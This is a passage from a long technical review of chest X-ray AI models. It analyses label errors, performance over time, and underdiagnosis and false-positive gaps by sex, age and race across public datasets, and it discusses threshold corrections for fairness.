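The labels come from programs that extract findings from the radiologists' written reports; nobody reread the X-rays for the study. CheXpert, a program that shares its name with the Stanford image collection, uses fixed rules to search for listed phrases. CheXbert is a later program built on a language model. When the researchers replaced CheXpert's labels for the veterans with CheXbert's, AUROC rose for 13 of the 14 labels, with the same network and images. Cardiomegaly rose the most, from 0.753 to 0.862. With the CheXbert labels, the network would do better on the veterans than on the held-out images for eight labels and worse for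 six. However, this comparison may mix two labelling methods, and the study gives no CheXbert results for the held-out images.

The number of positive images changed too. CheXpert marked 31,461 of the veterans' X-rays as showing cardiomegaly, and CheXbert marked 21,151. If the network could not distinguish the extra 10,310 images from images without the finding, about 67% of CheXpert's positives would have the AUROC of CheXbert's positives, 0.862, and the other 33% would be at chance. The overall AUROC would then be 0.67 × 0.862 + 0.33 × 0.5 = 0.74, close to the 0.753 that the researchers measured. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, CheXpert marked 33,970 images and CheXbert 7,466, and the same calculation gives 0.22 × 0.600 + 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.52, compared with a measured 0.519.

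The extra labels therefore behaved almost like noise. They could be errors by CheXpert or mild cases that the network cannot detect. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, errors are more likely. CheXpert labeled it in 16.1% of the veterans' studies, compared with 3.2% of studies in MIMIC-CXR, and a rate five times as high is implausible in outpatients. CheXbert labeled it in about 3.5% of the veterans' studies.

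The preprint provides a partial check on the cardiomegaly labels by comparing them with the diagnoses in the veterans' medical records. CheXpert marked 4,381 more studies than CheXbert did, and only 8% of that difference came from patients with a recorded diagnosis of an enlarged heart, compared with 25% of CheXbert's positives. That favours CheXbert, though doctors may also be less likely to record a mild case.

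Chandrashekar and colleagues also suggest that the network did poorly on enlarged cardiomediastinum because the source data had too few examples. But MIMIC-CXR has 7,179 positive studies for that label and only 4,390 for fracture and 2,011 for other pleural findings, and the network's performance fell much less on those two. The researchers also conclude that the veterans' labels were more consistent, because the two programs disagreed about cardiomegaly on 13.7% of the veterans' studies and 39.1% of the MIMIC-CXR studies. Most of those disagreements probably don't matter. For pneumothorax, the programs disagreed on 100,543 MIMIC-CXR studies, but only 10,358 studies were labelled positive. Nearly all the disputes must therefore have been over whether a report ruled the finding out or did not mention it, and the image is not labelled positive in either case.

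A better check is how often the programs agreed on the positives. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, both programs marked 64% of the positive MIMIC-CXR studies, but CheXbert confirmed only 17% of the veterans' studies that CheXpert had marked. For cardiomegaly, the figures were 80% and 62%. For pleural effusion, which the network detected well in both places, both figures were about 95% or more. On this measure, the veterans' labels are less certain for the two findings that changed most, and part of the apparent performance gap is an annotation shift.

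The researchers also tested a second network, trained on Stanford's CheXpert collection, that ranked first on the collection's public leaderboard in January 2024. On the veterans, its AUROC was within 0.04 of the first network's for every label, whichever program supplied the labels. It also did poorly on enlarged cardiomediastinum, fractures and lung lesions, so these weaknesses are probably not specific to one network or to the Boston training data.

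### Later years

The network's AUROC on the veterans' images also fell from 2020 to 2022 for every label except consolidation and other pleural findings, which peaked in 2020. Chandrashekar and colleagues found larger differences between study years than between any of the other subgroups they examined. They suggest this happened because the training images date from 2011 to 2016 and because the pandemic changed which patients came in and why. They could not test the pandemic explanation because they had no COVID-19 labels. They also could not compare years in MIMIC-CXR, because its publishers altered the dates to protect patients' privacy.

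If the decline is real, a test on the veterans' X-rays from 2019 would have overestimated the model's performance in 2022, even at the same hospital. The labels may explain some of the decline. CheXpert's unreliable label for enlarged cardiomediastinum became more common over the years, as did atelectasis and pleural effusion.

### Results by sex and age at the new hospital

Chandrashekar and colleagues report that the network performed about equally well on men and women in both collections. They attribute the network's good results on the few women among the veterans to the source data, which had nearly equal numbers of men and women. When they compared the two hospitals separately for each sex, performance differed significantly only for men, on enlarged cardiomediastinum and support devices, the same two labels as in the full comparison.

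These numbers are too small to establish that the results were equal. Only 2,390 of the veterans were women. If they had X-rays as often as the men, they account for about 6,100 studies, and a finding present in 4% of those studies would appear in about 240. The held-out test provides even weaker evidence. About half of its 293 patients were presumably women, which would make the margin of error on a gap for women about 1.4 times as wide as for everyone. For fractures that is at least 0.15 in either direction, so the network could have lost 0.15 of AUROC on women without the study detecting it. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that a difference that is not significant is not evidence of equal performance.

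The explanation about balanced data is plausible, but the study did not test it. That would require training several networks on different proportions of women and testing them all on the same veterans. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020) reports a similar experiment within one collection. The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks on NIH images from only men or only women, and AUROC was consistently lower for whichever sex was missing from training. The result held for two other types of network and in a second collection. Training on one sex is an extreme case, though, and the Edinburgh study's PadChest results for women suggest that balanced data does not always prevent a performance gap.

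The network's AUROC varied less with age among the veterans than in the held-out test. Among the veterans, it hardly changed between age groups, except for atelectasis. In some age groups, AUROC for enlarged cardiomediastinum and support devices was 0.15 to 0.2 lower among the veterans than in the held-out test. The six age groups averaged about 49 patients each in the held-out test, so its results would vary by chance even if the network worked equally well at all ages. The veterans' results were probably more stable because their sample was much larger. The study did not report results by race.

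The paper's abstract reports "minimal domain shift" except for enlarged cardiomediastinum, but it also says the study reveals "the significant impact of domain shift and demographic factors". The AUROC results fit the first summary better, since most of the gaps are small, a few are gains, and the largest is mostly a labelling problem. Still, "minimal" overstates the result, because five labels lost 0.06 or more and the held-out test was too small to show whether three of those losses were real. The claim about demographic factors has the least support, since the researchers found little difference by sex or age and the clearest subgroup difference was by year. The study measured only AUROC, so it doesn't show how many cases the network would have missed, or how many false alarms it would have raised, with a threshold carried over from the source hospital.

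### How patient mix changes an overall score

A hospital where 93% of patients are men can get a different overall result from the same model even if the model works exactly as before for each sex. Overall sensitivity is an average of the sensitivities for men and women, weighted by their shares of the patients who have the disease:

overall sensitivity = (men's share × sensitivity in men) + (women's share × sensitivity in women)

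Suppose a model catches 80% of cases in men and 70% in women at both Boston hospitals, and each sex makes up the same share of cases as of patients.

| | Calculation | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Source mix (47.4% women) | 0.526 × 0.80 + 0.474 × 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Veterans' mix (6.7% women) | 0.933 × 0.80 + 0.067 × 0.70 | 0.79 |

Overall sensitivity appears to improve by 0.04, although it did not change for men or women. The apparent gain equals the gap between men and women multiplied by the change in women's share, 0.10 × 0.407. A model moved from the veterans to the general hospital would appear to lose 0.04.

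More seriously, the overall figure can hide a real loss. If sensitivity in women fell from 0.70 to 0.50 at the veterans' hospital, the overall figure would be 0.78, still higher than the 0.75 at the source. Even if the model caught only 10% of the cases in women, the overall figure would be 0.75. A hospital that compared only the overall results would see no performance gap.

To separate the two effects, the hospital can reweight its own results to the source's patient mix, a method called direct standardisation. In the example where nothing changed, this gives 0.526 × 0.80 + 0.474 × 0.70, or 0.75, so the gap is zero. Where sensitivity in women fell to 0.50, it gives 0.66, which reveals the loss. The method needs a reliable estimate for women, which is hard to get when there are few women. It also works for the false positive rate, with weights taken from the patients without the disease.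 It does not work in this simple form for AUROC, which is calculated from pairs of patients, because some pairs compare a man with a woman.

Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues (2025), in *Apples-to-Apples*, used the same method to compare how common findings are in different collections. Pleural effusion is present in 40.0% of studies in the Stanford CheXpert collection but only 11.9% of NIH studies, and the Stanford patients are much older. The researchers reweighted the Stanford patients to match the NIH mix of age and sex, but the paper reports the adjusted figure as 31.1% in one table and 39.2% in another. Age and sex therefore explain either about a third of the difference or almost none of it. Sicker patients and different labelling rules are likely reasons for the rest.

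### Who is in the public collections

Many developers train models on public chest X-ray collections, so the patients in those collections determine which groups appear in the training data. The table gives figures that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compiled for six collections in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Shares are of images, and the last column shows whether a collection records race.

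| Collection | Location | Women | Under 40 | 60 to 80 | Over 80 | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 47.8% | 13.8% | 40.0% | 15.1% | 61.0% White, 15.6% Black, 3.1% Asian, 20.3% other |
| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 40.7% | 13.9% | 39.0% | 16.0% | 56.4% White, 5.4% Black, 10.5% Asian, 27.8% other |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 43.5% | 32.5% | 22.7% | 0.9% | Not recorded |
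| SIIM | Bethesda, Maryland | 44.6% | 32.3% | 23.9% | 0.9% | Not recorded |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 50.4% | 12.9% | 38.0% | 22.6% | Not recorded |
| VinDr-CXR | Hanoi, Vietnam | 43.1% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 5.1% | Not recorded |

At least 40% of the images in each collection are of women, so testing a model on all six would still not show how it performs on the veterans, who are 93% male. Outside the United States, a German hospital collection described in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* is closer to the veteran population, with 35% women and a mean age of 66.

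Age differs more than sex. The NIH Clinical Center admits patients for research on particular diseases, and its patients are young for a hospital. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* reports a mean age of 47 for the NIH data, compared with 60 for both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Badawy and colleagues counted 1,135 NIH studies from patients aged 80 or over, about 1% of the collection, and 35,766 in CheXpert. Among the Boston veterans, patients over 80 account for 17.6% of studies. A developer who uses only NIH images has very little evidence about how well a model works for patients in this age group.

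These figures are less exact than they look. In the table above, 21.8% of the VinDr-CXR images come from patients under 18, who are part of the 37.8% under 40. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* describes the same collection as adult, with a mean age of 54 and a standard deviation of 18 years. Missing ages stored as zero could explain the discrepancy. Hospitals also record sex and age differently. According to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, patients report their own sex in MIMIC-CXR and the NIH collection, while clinicians assign it in CheXpert. MIMIC-CXR gives a patient's age at the first admission, and the other two give it at the time of the X-ray. Selecting images also changes the demographic mix. Women made up 34% of the CheXpert images in the Edinburgh study, which used only back-to-front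 views, compared with 41% in the table.

Most public chest X-ray collections don't report race. An earlier study by the radiologist Paul Yi and colleagues, cited in a Radiological Society of North America press release, found that 17% of 23 public collections reported race or ethnicity. Besides the four in the table, VinDr-PCXR, a collection of children's X-rays from Vietnam, has no race data. The Indiana images that Zech and colleagues used as their third hospital have no public breakdown of age, sex or race.

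Even MIMIC-CXR does not include race with the images, so researchers have to link each patient to a separate database of hospital records, MIMIC-IV, and the link often fails. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) found age and sex for 94.6% of 60,547 patients but race or ethnicity for only 79.0%. Of the patients with a record of race or ethnicity, 63.4% were White, 17.1% Black, 6.4% Hispanic or Latino and 3.6% Asian, and the rest were other or unknown. The 12,692 patients without one are unlikely to be a random sample, because the records come from hospital admissions and many people go home from the emergency department. A comparison of racial groups in MIMIC-CXR therefore mostly covers patients who were ill enough to be admitted.

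That leaves two American hospitals as the main public source of evidence on race and chest X-ray models, and their patients differ in race and ethnicity. In Lotfinia and colleagues' test data from the two hospitals, 1,567 of the 2,082 Black patients and all 552 Hispanic or Latino patients came from Boston, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford. If researchers pool the data, a difference between Black and Asian patients may come from differences in the hospitals' scanners, labels or patients' illnesses, so they have to compare racial groups within each hospital.

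## Race and sex differences in chest X-ray errors at one decision threshold

MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, is also at the centre of a dispute about race and chest X-ray models that began in 2021. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* found that neural networks classified sick patients as healthy more often if the patients were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and four colleagues, mostly in Toronto and at MIT, trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, on Stanford's CheXpert, on the NIH images and on all three together, which total 707,626 X-rays from 129,819 patients. The networks used only the images and had average AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86 on held-out patients from the same collections. The study therefore measured subgroup gaps on source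 data and did not test the networks at a new hospital.

An image is labelled "no finding" when none of the disease labels is positive. Among images with at least one finding, the underdiagnosis rate is the share that the network calls "no finding". Among images without any finding, the overdiagnosis rate is the share that the network calls abnormal. The researchers used one decision threshold for all patients, set to maximise the F1 score.

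In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three collections for which the study had race and insurance data, the underdiagnosis rate differed by 0.122 between the best and worst of four groups defined by race and sex, or about 12 more missed cases per 100 X-rays that show disease. Patients who belonged to two of the disadvantaged groups often had higher underdiagnosis rates than either group as a whole, and the networks missed disease in Hispanic women more often than in White women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined data. In the NIH images, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates instead, but only about 60 of the NIH test images came from patients over 80.

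*CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study from the same group, measured sensitivity separately for each finding. On MIMIC-CXR, sensitivity was lower for women than for men in 10 of 13 findings, and lower for Hispanic patients than for the median racial group in 9 of 13. The gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest sensitivity averaged 0.226 and reached 0.440 for pneumonia. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, because one of the six groups, Native American patients, accounts for only 0.29% of the images with a recorded race. That is about 80 test images, and only a few of those would show pneumonia.

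The groups with the most underdiagnosis usually had the least overdiagnosis. The 2021 study treats this as evidence against random error, since a network that was worse at reading some patients' X-rays would make more mistakes of both kinds. It concludes that the networks selectively labeled patients in these underdiagnosed groups as healthy. This matters most in triage, where a patient wrongly labeled healthy goes to the back of the queue.

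### Objections to the underdiagnosis study

*Nature Medicine*, which had published the study, printed two letters criticizing it in 2022. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that patient groups within a dataset can differ in the same ways that hospitals do, through population, prevalence and annotation shifts. Researchers can correct for a population or prevalence shift by resampling, reweighting or moving thresholds, but an annotation shift usually requires new labels, and the underdiagnosis rate does not show which kind of shift is responsible.

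In CheXpert, for example, the prevalence of the label "no finding" differs by race and age. Among women over 40, 7% of White patients' images, 9% of Asian patients' and 9% of Black patients' have the label. Among women under 40, the shares are 15% for White patients, 14% for Asian patients and 21% for Black patients.

A difference in prevalence does not by itself change error rates at a fixed threshold, as the screening clinic example showed. But networks can estimate a patient's age from an X-ray, and so can learn that young patients are more often healthy. For Black women, the odds of "no finding" are 0.09/0.91 = 0.099 over 40 and 0.21/0.79 = 0.266 under 40, which is 2.7 times as high. Suppose two of these women, one over 40 and one under 40, have equally ambiguous lungs on their X-rays, and a network gives the older woman a 30% probability of being healthy. If it adjusts correctly for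 age, it gives the younger woman 54%. At a threshold of 0.5, it labels only the younger woman healthy. Both probabilities are well calibrated, but the network will miss disease more often in young women.

Another problem is that the 2021 study took its labels from doctors' reports, for the test images as well as the training images, even though it suggested that doctors may already underdiagnose some groups. Suppose radiologists overlooked disease in 20 of 100 sick women. A network that recognised all 100 as sick would be marked wrong on those 20, while a network that copied the radiologists' mistakes would get a perfect score. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that such data can make a fair model look biased or a biased model look fair. They also note that the program that produced the CheXpert labels had an F1 score of only 0.76 for "no finding" when compared with radiologists.

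The argument about labels does not explain the result, though it is right in general. The 20 disputed women would count as overdiagnosed, because they are labeled healthy and the network classifies them as sick, but the study found the least overdiagnosis in the groups it considered underserved. If radiologists did miss disease in those groups, the true underdiagnosis gap could be larger than the measured one. The prevalence argument fits the result much better, since it predicts more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis in the same patients.

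Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argued in the other letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, that researchers must rule out confounding factors before attributing a difference to a patient group. Age is an obvious candidate, because Black patients in both American collections are younger on average than White patients. The journal published a reply to both letters in 2022. The original paper had already taken the position that a group is still at a disadvantage if its disease is missed more often because the disease is rarer in that group, so equal underdiagnosis rates remain desirable.

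### Ranking and threshold

Neither side of this exchange showed whether the networks were worse at recognising disease in some groups. That depends on the AUROC within each group, and two groups with the same AUROC can have very different error rates at one threshold.

Suppose a model's scores for healthy and ill patients in group A are normally distributed with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. In group B every score is 0.4 lower. Within either group, the score of a random ill patient minus that of a random healthy patient has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, because the 0.4 cancels out. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, so both groups have an AUROC of Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

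| Group | Mean score, healthy | Mean score, ill | AUROC | Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| B | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| B, own threshold | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

At the shared threshold, the model misses 33 of every 100 ill patients in group B and 20 in group A, and it raises half as many false alarms in group B. The 2021 study took this pattern as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, and it was right that patients in group B are missed more often. But the model ranks their images as well as anyone else's, and moving the threshold for group B to 0.76 removes the whole difference without retraining. If the AUROC for group B had been lower, no threshold could have matched both the sensitivity and the false positive rate of group A.

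Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, looked for this pattern in a DenseNet-121 trained on the two American collections. The model's AUROC for "no finding" and pleural effusion differed by only 0.01 or 0.02 among White, Asian and Black patients, but its false positive rate differed by up to 0.08 and its sensitivity by up to 0.07.

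They also tested how much of the difference in error rates came from the patients' ages and illnesses. In MIMIC-CXR, 38% of Black patients' X-rays had no finding, compared with 29% of White patients', and 16% showed a pleural effusion, compared with 27%. The researchers resampled the held-out images with replacement so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease prevalence. The gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate shrank but did not disappear. Resampling can correct only for recorded differences, so the remaining gaps could still come from severity of illness or labelling.

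Other evidence suggests that ranking can differ too. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, examined an existing large network pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They trained small classifiers on its output using CheXpert images, and set thresholds that gave an overall false positive rate of 0.20. They measured performance as sensitivity minus false positive rate, on test sets balanced for race, age and prevalence. For pleural effusion, the classifiers did 10.7% to 11.6% worse for Black patients than on average, and for "no finding" they did 6.8% to 7.8% worse for women. An ordinary DenseNet-121 had smaller gaps.

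This measure depends on both ranking and threshold placement. In the example above, it is 0.68 for group A and 0.61 for group B, a gap of about 10% that comes entirely from the shift in scores. But the pretrained network also had larger subgroup gaps in AUROC than the DenseNet-121, which a shift in scores cannot explain.

### 117 models tested within two hospitals

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the pattern in Glocker's DenseNet-121 holds more widely. They used nine public encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of several hundred numbers. Some were trained on chest X-rays and others on everyday photographs. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on its output for each of 13 findings, which gave 117 models. Each model used one threshold for all patients and hospitals, set to detect 80% of the positive images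 in a separate tuning set.

For each model they calculated AUROC, sensitivity and false positive rate by race, and took the difference between the highest group and the lowest. This difference is always positive, even if the model works equally well for everyone, because each group's result includes some random error. They estimated the size of that error as follows:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original, and include all the X-rays of each patient drawn.
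2. Calculate each group's result in the draw and subtract the same group's result in the full test set. Any real difference between groups cancels out, leaving only random error.
3. Take the highest of these deviations minus the lowest, and repeat the whole process 1,000 times.

The P-value is essentially the share of draws in which random error alone produced a gap at least as large as the observed one. The researchers corrected the P-values for the large number of models they tested.

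| Race gap in 117 models | Hospitals pooled | Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | Stanford (CheXpert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in AUROC | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Median gap in AUROC | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 117 | 107 | 54 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 0.210 | 0.118 | 0.059 |
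| Median false positive gap expected by chance | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.029 |

In Boston, the median false positive gap was 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and at Stanford it was 6. Pooling the two hospitals' data made the gap look much larger, at 21 per 100.

Pooling has this effect because racial groups are spread unevenly between the hospitals. Suppose a model has a false positive rate of 10% in Boston and 30% at Stanford, for patients of every race. All the Hispanic patients in the test data came from Boston, so their rate would be 10%. About 77% of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so their rate would be 0.77 × 30% + 0.23 × 10%, or about 25%. The pooled data would show a gap of 15 percentage points between the two groups, even though the rate at each hospital is the same for every race. One real model, for pneumothorax, falsely flagged 34% of Asian patients'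 X-rays and 11% of Hispanic patients' X-rays in the pooled data, and at least part of that gap may come from differences between the hospitals.

Pooling patients from two hospitals can also distort AUROC, because some of the pairs it compares have an ill patient from one hospital and a healthy patient from the other. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network gained most of its pooled AUROC from such pairs.

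The number of significant AUROC gaps fell from 40 to none, but the table supports pooling as the cause of the gaps only at Stanford, where the median gap was no larger than chance would produce. In Boston the median gap was as large as in the pooled data. It stopped being significant because the groups were smaller, which made the gap expected by chance larger.

The test could also easily miss differences large enough to matter to patients, such as a loss of 0.05 in AUROC for one racial group. The median critical value, the gap in AUROC at which a single test would become significant, was 0.082 in Boston and 0.065 at Stanford. To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers shuffled the race labels among patients and added random noise to the scores of the smallest group. When the noise produced a median AUROC gap of 0.078, the test detected it 64% of the time, but when the gap was 0.042,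 it did so only 25% of the time.

### Who is missed at the shared threshold

The direction of the false positive gaps matches the 2021 study. In Boston, Hispanic patients had the lowest false positive rate in 89 of the 117 models and the lowest sensitivity in 61. White patients had the highest false positive rate in 75. At Stanford, where the data had no Hispanic group, Black patients had the lowest false positive rate in 68 models and the lowest sensitivity in 69. Age alone does not explain the race gap, because it also appeared among Boston patients under 40. In that group, the median model had a sensitivity of 50% for Hispanic patients and 70% for White patients, with false positive rates of 13% and 28%.

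However, no racial gap in sensitivity was significant at either hospital. Far fewer images have a finding than lack one, so estimates of sensitivity are less precise than estimates of the false positive rate. The evidence that disease is missed more often in Hispanic and Black patients comes from a consistent pattern across many models. In Boston, the same group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, compared with about 29 expected if the two were unrelated. The pattern was much weaker at Stanford, with 48 models compared with 39 expected. The 117 models also share patients and encoders, so they are not independent evidence.

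Differences between men and women followed a similar pattern. The gap in false positive rate was significant in 93 of the 117 models in Boston and 55 at Stanford, and the sex with fewer false positives usually had more missed findings. AUROC differed significantly by sex only in PadChest, the Spanish collection, where it did so in 8 of 54 models. Seven of those 8 models detect an enlarged heart, and their AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women than for men.

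Comparing only patients with the same X-ray view and in the same age band reduced the number of models with a significant race gap in false positive rate, averaged over both hospitals, from 114 to 88. View and age therefore explain some of the gap but not most of it. The choice of encoder mattered even less. Lotfinia and colleagues built another 299 models, most of them on encoders they had pretrained themselves, some with equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group. The median false positive gap was 0.096 with the balanced encoders, 0.092 with the public ones and 0.093 with an untrained encoder that had random weights. The gap therefore more likely comes from the patients, the images, the labels or the final classifier than from anything an encoder learned in pretraining.

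Age is an exception because models often rank patients better in some age bands than in others, and a hospital cannot fix that by moving a threshold. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between age bands in 64 of the 117 models, and the false positive rate differed in 116. The Edinburgh study also found large differences in AUROC by age. Models that rank young or old patients poorly need better training data or a different design. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a large age gap in newer models too, with underdiagnosis on MIMIC-CXR differing by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

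Age also accounts for most of the differences by insurance. Among X-rays from patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, 81% came from patients aged 60 or over, compared with 28% among X-rays from Medicaid patients. AUROC differed significantly by insurance in 59 models, but in none when the researchers compared patients within the same age band. This does not overturn the 2021 finding about Medicaid, since that study had already excluded Medicare patients because of their age.

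All 117 models are simple classifiers on top of fixed encoders, with thresholds that caught 80% of positives in the tuning set. Developers of commercial products usually adjust the whole network and may choose quite different thresholds. Race was available at only two hospitals, both in the United States. Two of the encoders were pretrained on many of the test images, but leaving them out did not change the main results.

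### Repeated X-rays and false discoveries

Many studies of subgroup gaps count images as if each came from a different patient. The Boston test set has 44,636 images from 11,179 patients, about four each, and X-rays of the same chest tend to get the same result. If all four images always got the same result, treating them as independent would overstate the amount of data fourfold and underestimate random error by a factor of √4 = 2. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the false positive gap expected by chance was 2.1 times as large when they resampled patients as when they counted images. The ratio was 1.4 for sensitivity and 1.2 for AUROC.

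They then shuffled race at random among patients, so any gap had to be due to chance. A test that counted images found a statistically significant false positive gap 52% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. The test that resampled patients found one 5.2% of the time.

The main result of the 2021 study holds after this correction. Its gap of 0.122 is more than three times the 0.036 that chance would produce after allowing for repeated images. Of 21 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate from published chest X-ray studies, 16 remained significant. Of 34 published differences in AUROC from several types of imaging, only one was significant by the usual method and none by a more cautious one.

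### Thresholds by X-ray view and for rare findings

Since the errors arise largely at the threshold, researchers have tried to reduce them by adjusting it. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, set a separate threshold for each X-ray view, which hospitals normally record with the image. If scores run higher on portable X-rays and one racial group has more of them, a single threshold will produce a racial gap even if race itself does not affect the scores. The table uses figures compiled by Lotfinia and colleagues to show the difference in detecting any abnormality between the three racial groups' best and worst results. All the tests used Boston images.

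| Trained on | Threshold | Gap in sensitivity | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | One for all | 0.077 | 0.092 |
| Boston | One per view | 0.042 | 0.079 |
| Stanford | One for all | 0.075 | 0.109 |
| Stanford | One per view | 0.054 | 0.105 |

Setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view cut the sensitivity gap by 45% for the Boston model and 28% for the imported Stanford model. It did much less for false positives.

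The Stanford model in the table had never seen Boston images in training, yet its racial gap in sensitivity there was almost the same as that of the model trained in Boston, and its false positive gap was only slightly larger. In this one case, a locally trained model would have had most of the same racial gap as the one brought in from another hospital.

Rare findings are harder, because a model can rank images reasonably well for a rare finding and still miss nearly every case. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, trained a network on MIMIC-CXR images with 40 labels, 13 of which they classed as rare. They first chose each finding's threshold to maximise F1. Then, without changing the model's scores, they chose new thresholds for the rare findings to catch as many cases as possible in the worst-off patient group, while requiring at least 5% of positive calls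 to be correct on the tuning data. Each finding still had one threshold for all patients.

| Share of rare findings missed, MIMIC-CXR | F1 thresholds | New thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 86.6% | 74.1% |
| Worst-off sex | 91.2% | 79.5% |
| Worst-off age group | 98.3% | 87.3% |
| Worst-off racial group | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Worst-off insurance group | 90.2% | 81.9% |

Lowering the shared threshold helped every group, but the worst-off racial group gained only about half as much as patients overall. The gap between that group and the overall figure grew from 8 to 14 percentage points.

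The new thresholds also create more work, because the network flagged 19.3 rare findings per 100 X-rays instead of 6.4. When the researchers required 10% of positive calls to be correct, the network flagged only 7.1 per 100 but missed 81.1% of the rare findings. On a Vietnamese collection, the new thresholds reduced the share missed from 47.1% to 26.9% but raised the number flagged from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100. That test had only 56 positive labels for the five rare categories, and half of its images lacked usable information on sex, so its results by group are very uncertain.

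### Separate thresholds for each group

A more direct solution is to give each racial group or sex its own threshold, as in the last row of the table for groups A and B. The case for this is strongest when the groups have equal AUROCs and only their scores are shifted, because separate thresholds then equalise both kinds of error without changing how the model ranks patients within each group. It needs no retraining, which matters to a hospital that buys a finished product. Bernhardt and colleagues list threshold adjustment among the remedies for differences in age and prevalence. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test separate thresholds, but they suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining a model, since none of their changes to pretraining closed the gap.

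The 2021 study argues against setting separate thresholds for each group. One objection is that this would require many patients. With four racial groups, two sexes and four age bands, a hospital would need 32 thresholds for each finding, or 416 for 13 findings. The 552 Hispanic patients in the Boston test set would be split among eight of those groups, an average of 69 each, and only a few patients in each group would have any given rare finding. A threshold based on so few cases could easily be further from the right value than the shared one.

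The hospital would also have to know each patient's race, and people do not always report it consistently. The 2021 study lacked race data for about 100,000 of the 371,858 X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, and it is unclear which threshold would apply to those patients or to patients of mixed ancestry.

If one group's AUROC is lower, matching both its sensitivity and its false positive rate to another group's generally means deliberately making the model worse for the group it serves better. The 2021 study questions whether that is ethical. A hospital could equalise only the underdiagnosis rate between groups, but this could open a large gap in overdiagnosis.

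Even where separate thresholds give each group the same sensitivity and false positive rate, a positive result is less likely to be correct in groups where the disease is rarer, as the screening clinic example showed. No imperfect model can equalise sensitivity, false positive rate and the share of positive results that are correct when the groups have different rates of disease.

Separate thresholds for each group cannot correct biased labels. If radiologists missed disease in one group, a threshold that appears to catch 80% of that group's cases actually catches 80% of the cases the radiologists recognised. Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the images the most effective remedy, and possibly the only one.

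These objections are weaker for X-ray view and for sex, which hospitals nearly always record and which divides patients into two large groups. For race, the evidence supports checking sensitivity and false positive rate in each group at the local hospital, but none of these studies has shown that race-specific thresholds help patients. A threshold set at the developer's hospital also might not suit the next one. The median false positive gap between racial groups was twice as large in Boston as at Stanford, so a correction of the right size for Boston could overcorrect at Stanford.

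## Whether corrections for fairness survive a move to other hospitals

Developers can correct a performance gap between subgroups by moving the threshold at which an image counts as positive, which leaves the network unchanged. They can also correct it during training, often by making the network rely less on signs of a patient's race, sex or age. They usually check training corrections on held-out images from the same source as the training images. The largest study of whether the gap stays small at other hospitals found no consistent evidence that it does.

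### Reading race from an image

Radiologists generally cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to do it, using patients' self-reported race. The networks' AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and it stayed high on images from other hospitals.

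The researchers then examined whether a network might be inferring race from body build, breast density and disease, which differ on average between racial groups. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the disease labels alone reached at most 0.61. A classifier that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65.

The information about race was not confined to one part of the image. Networks usually recognised race almost as well from one ninth of an X-ray as from the whole, and they did better than chance even on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. They also still recognised race after Gichoya and colleagues removed the information about bone density. The researchers could not find any feature that explained the result.

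### How researchers measure demographic encoding

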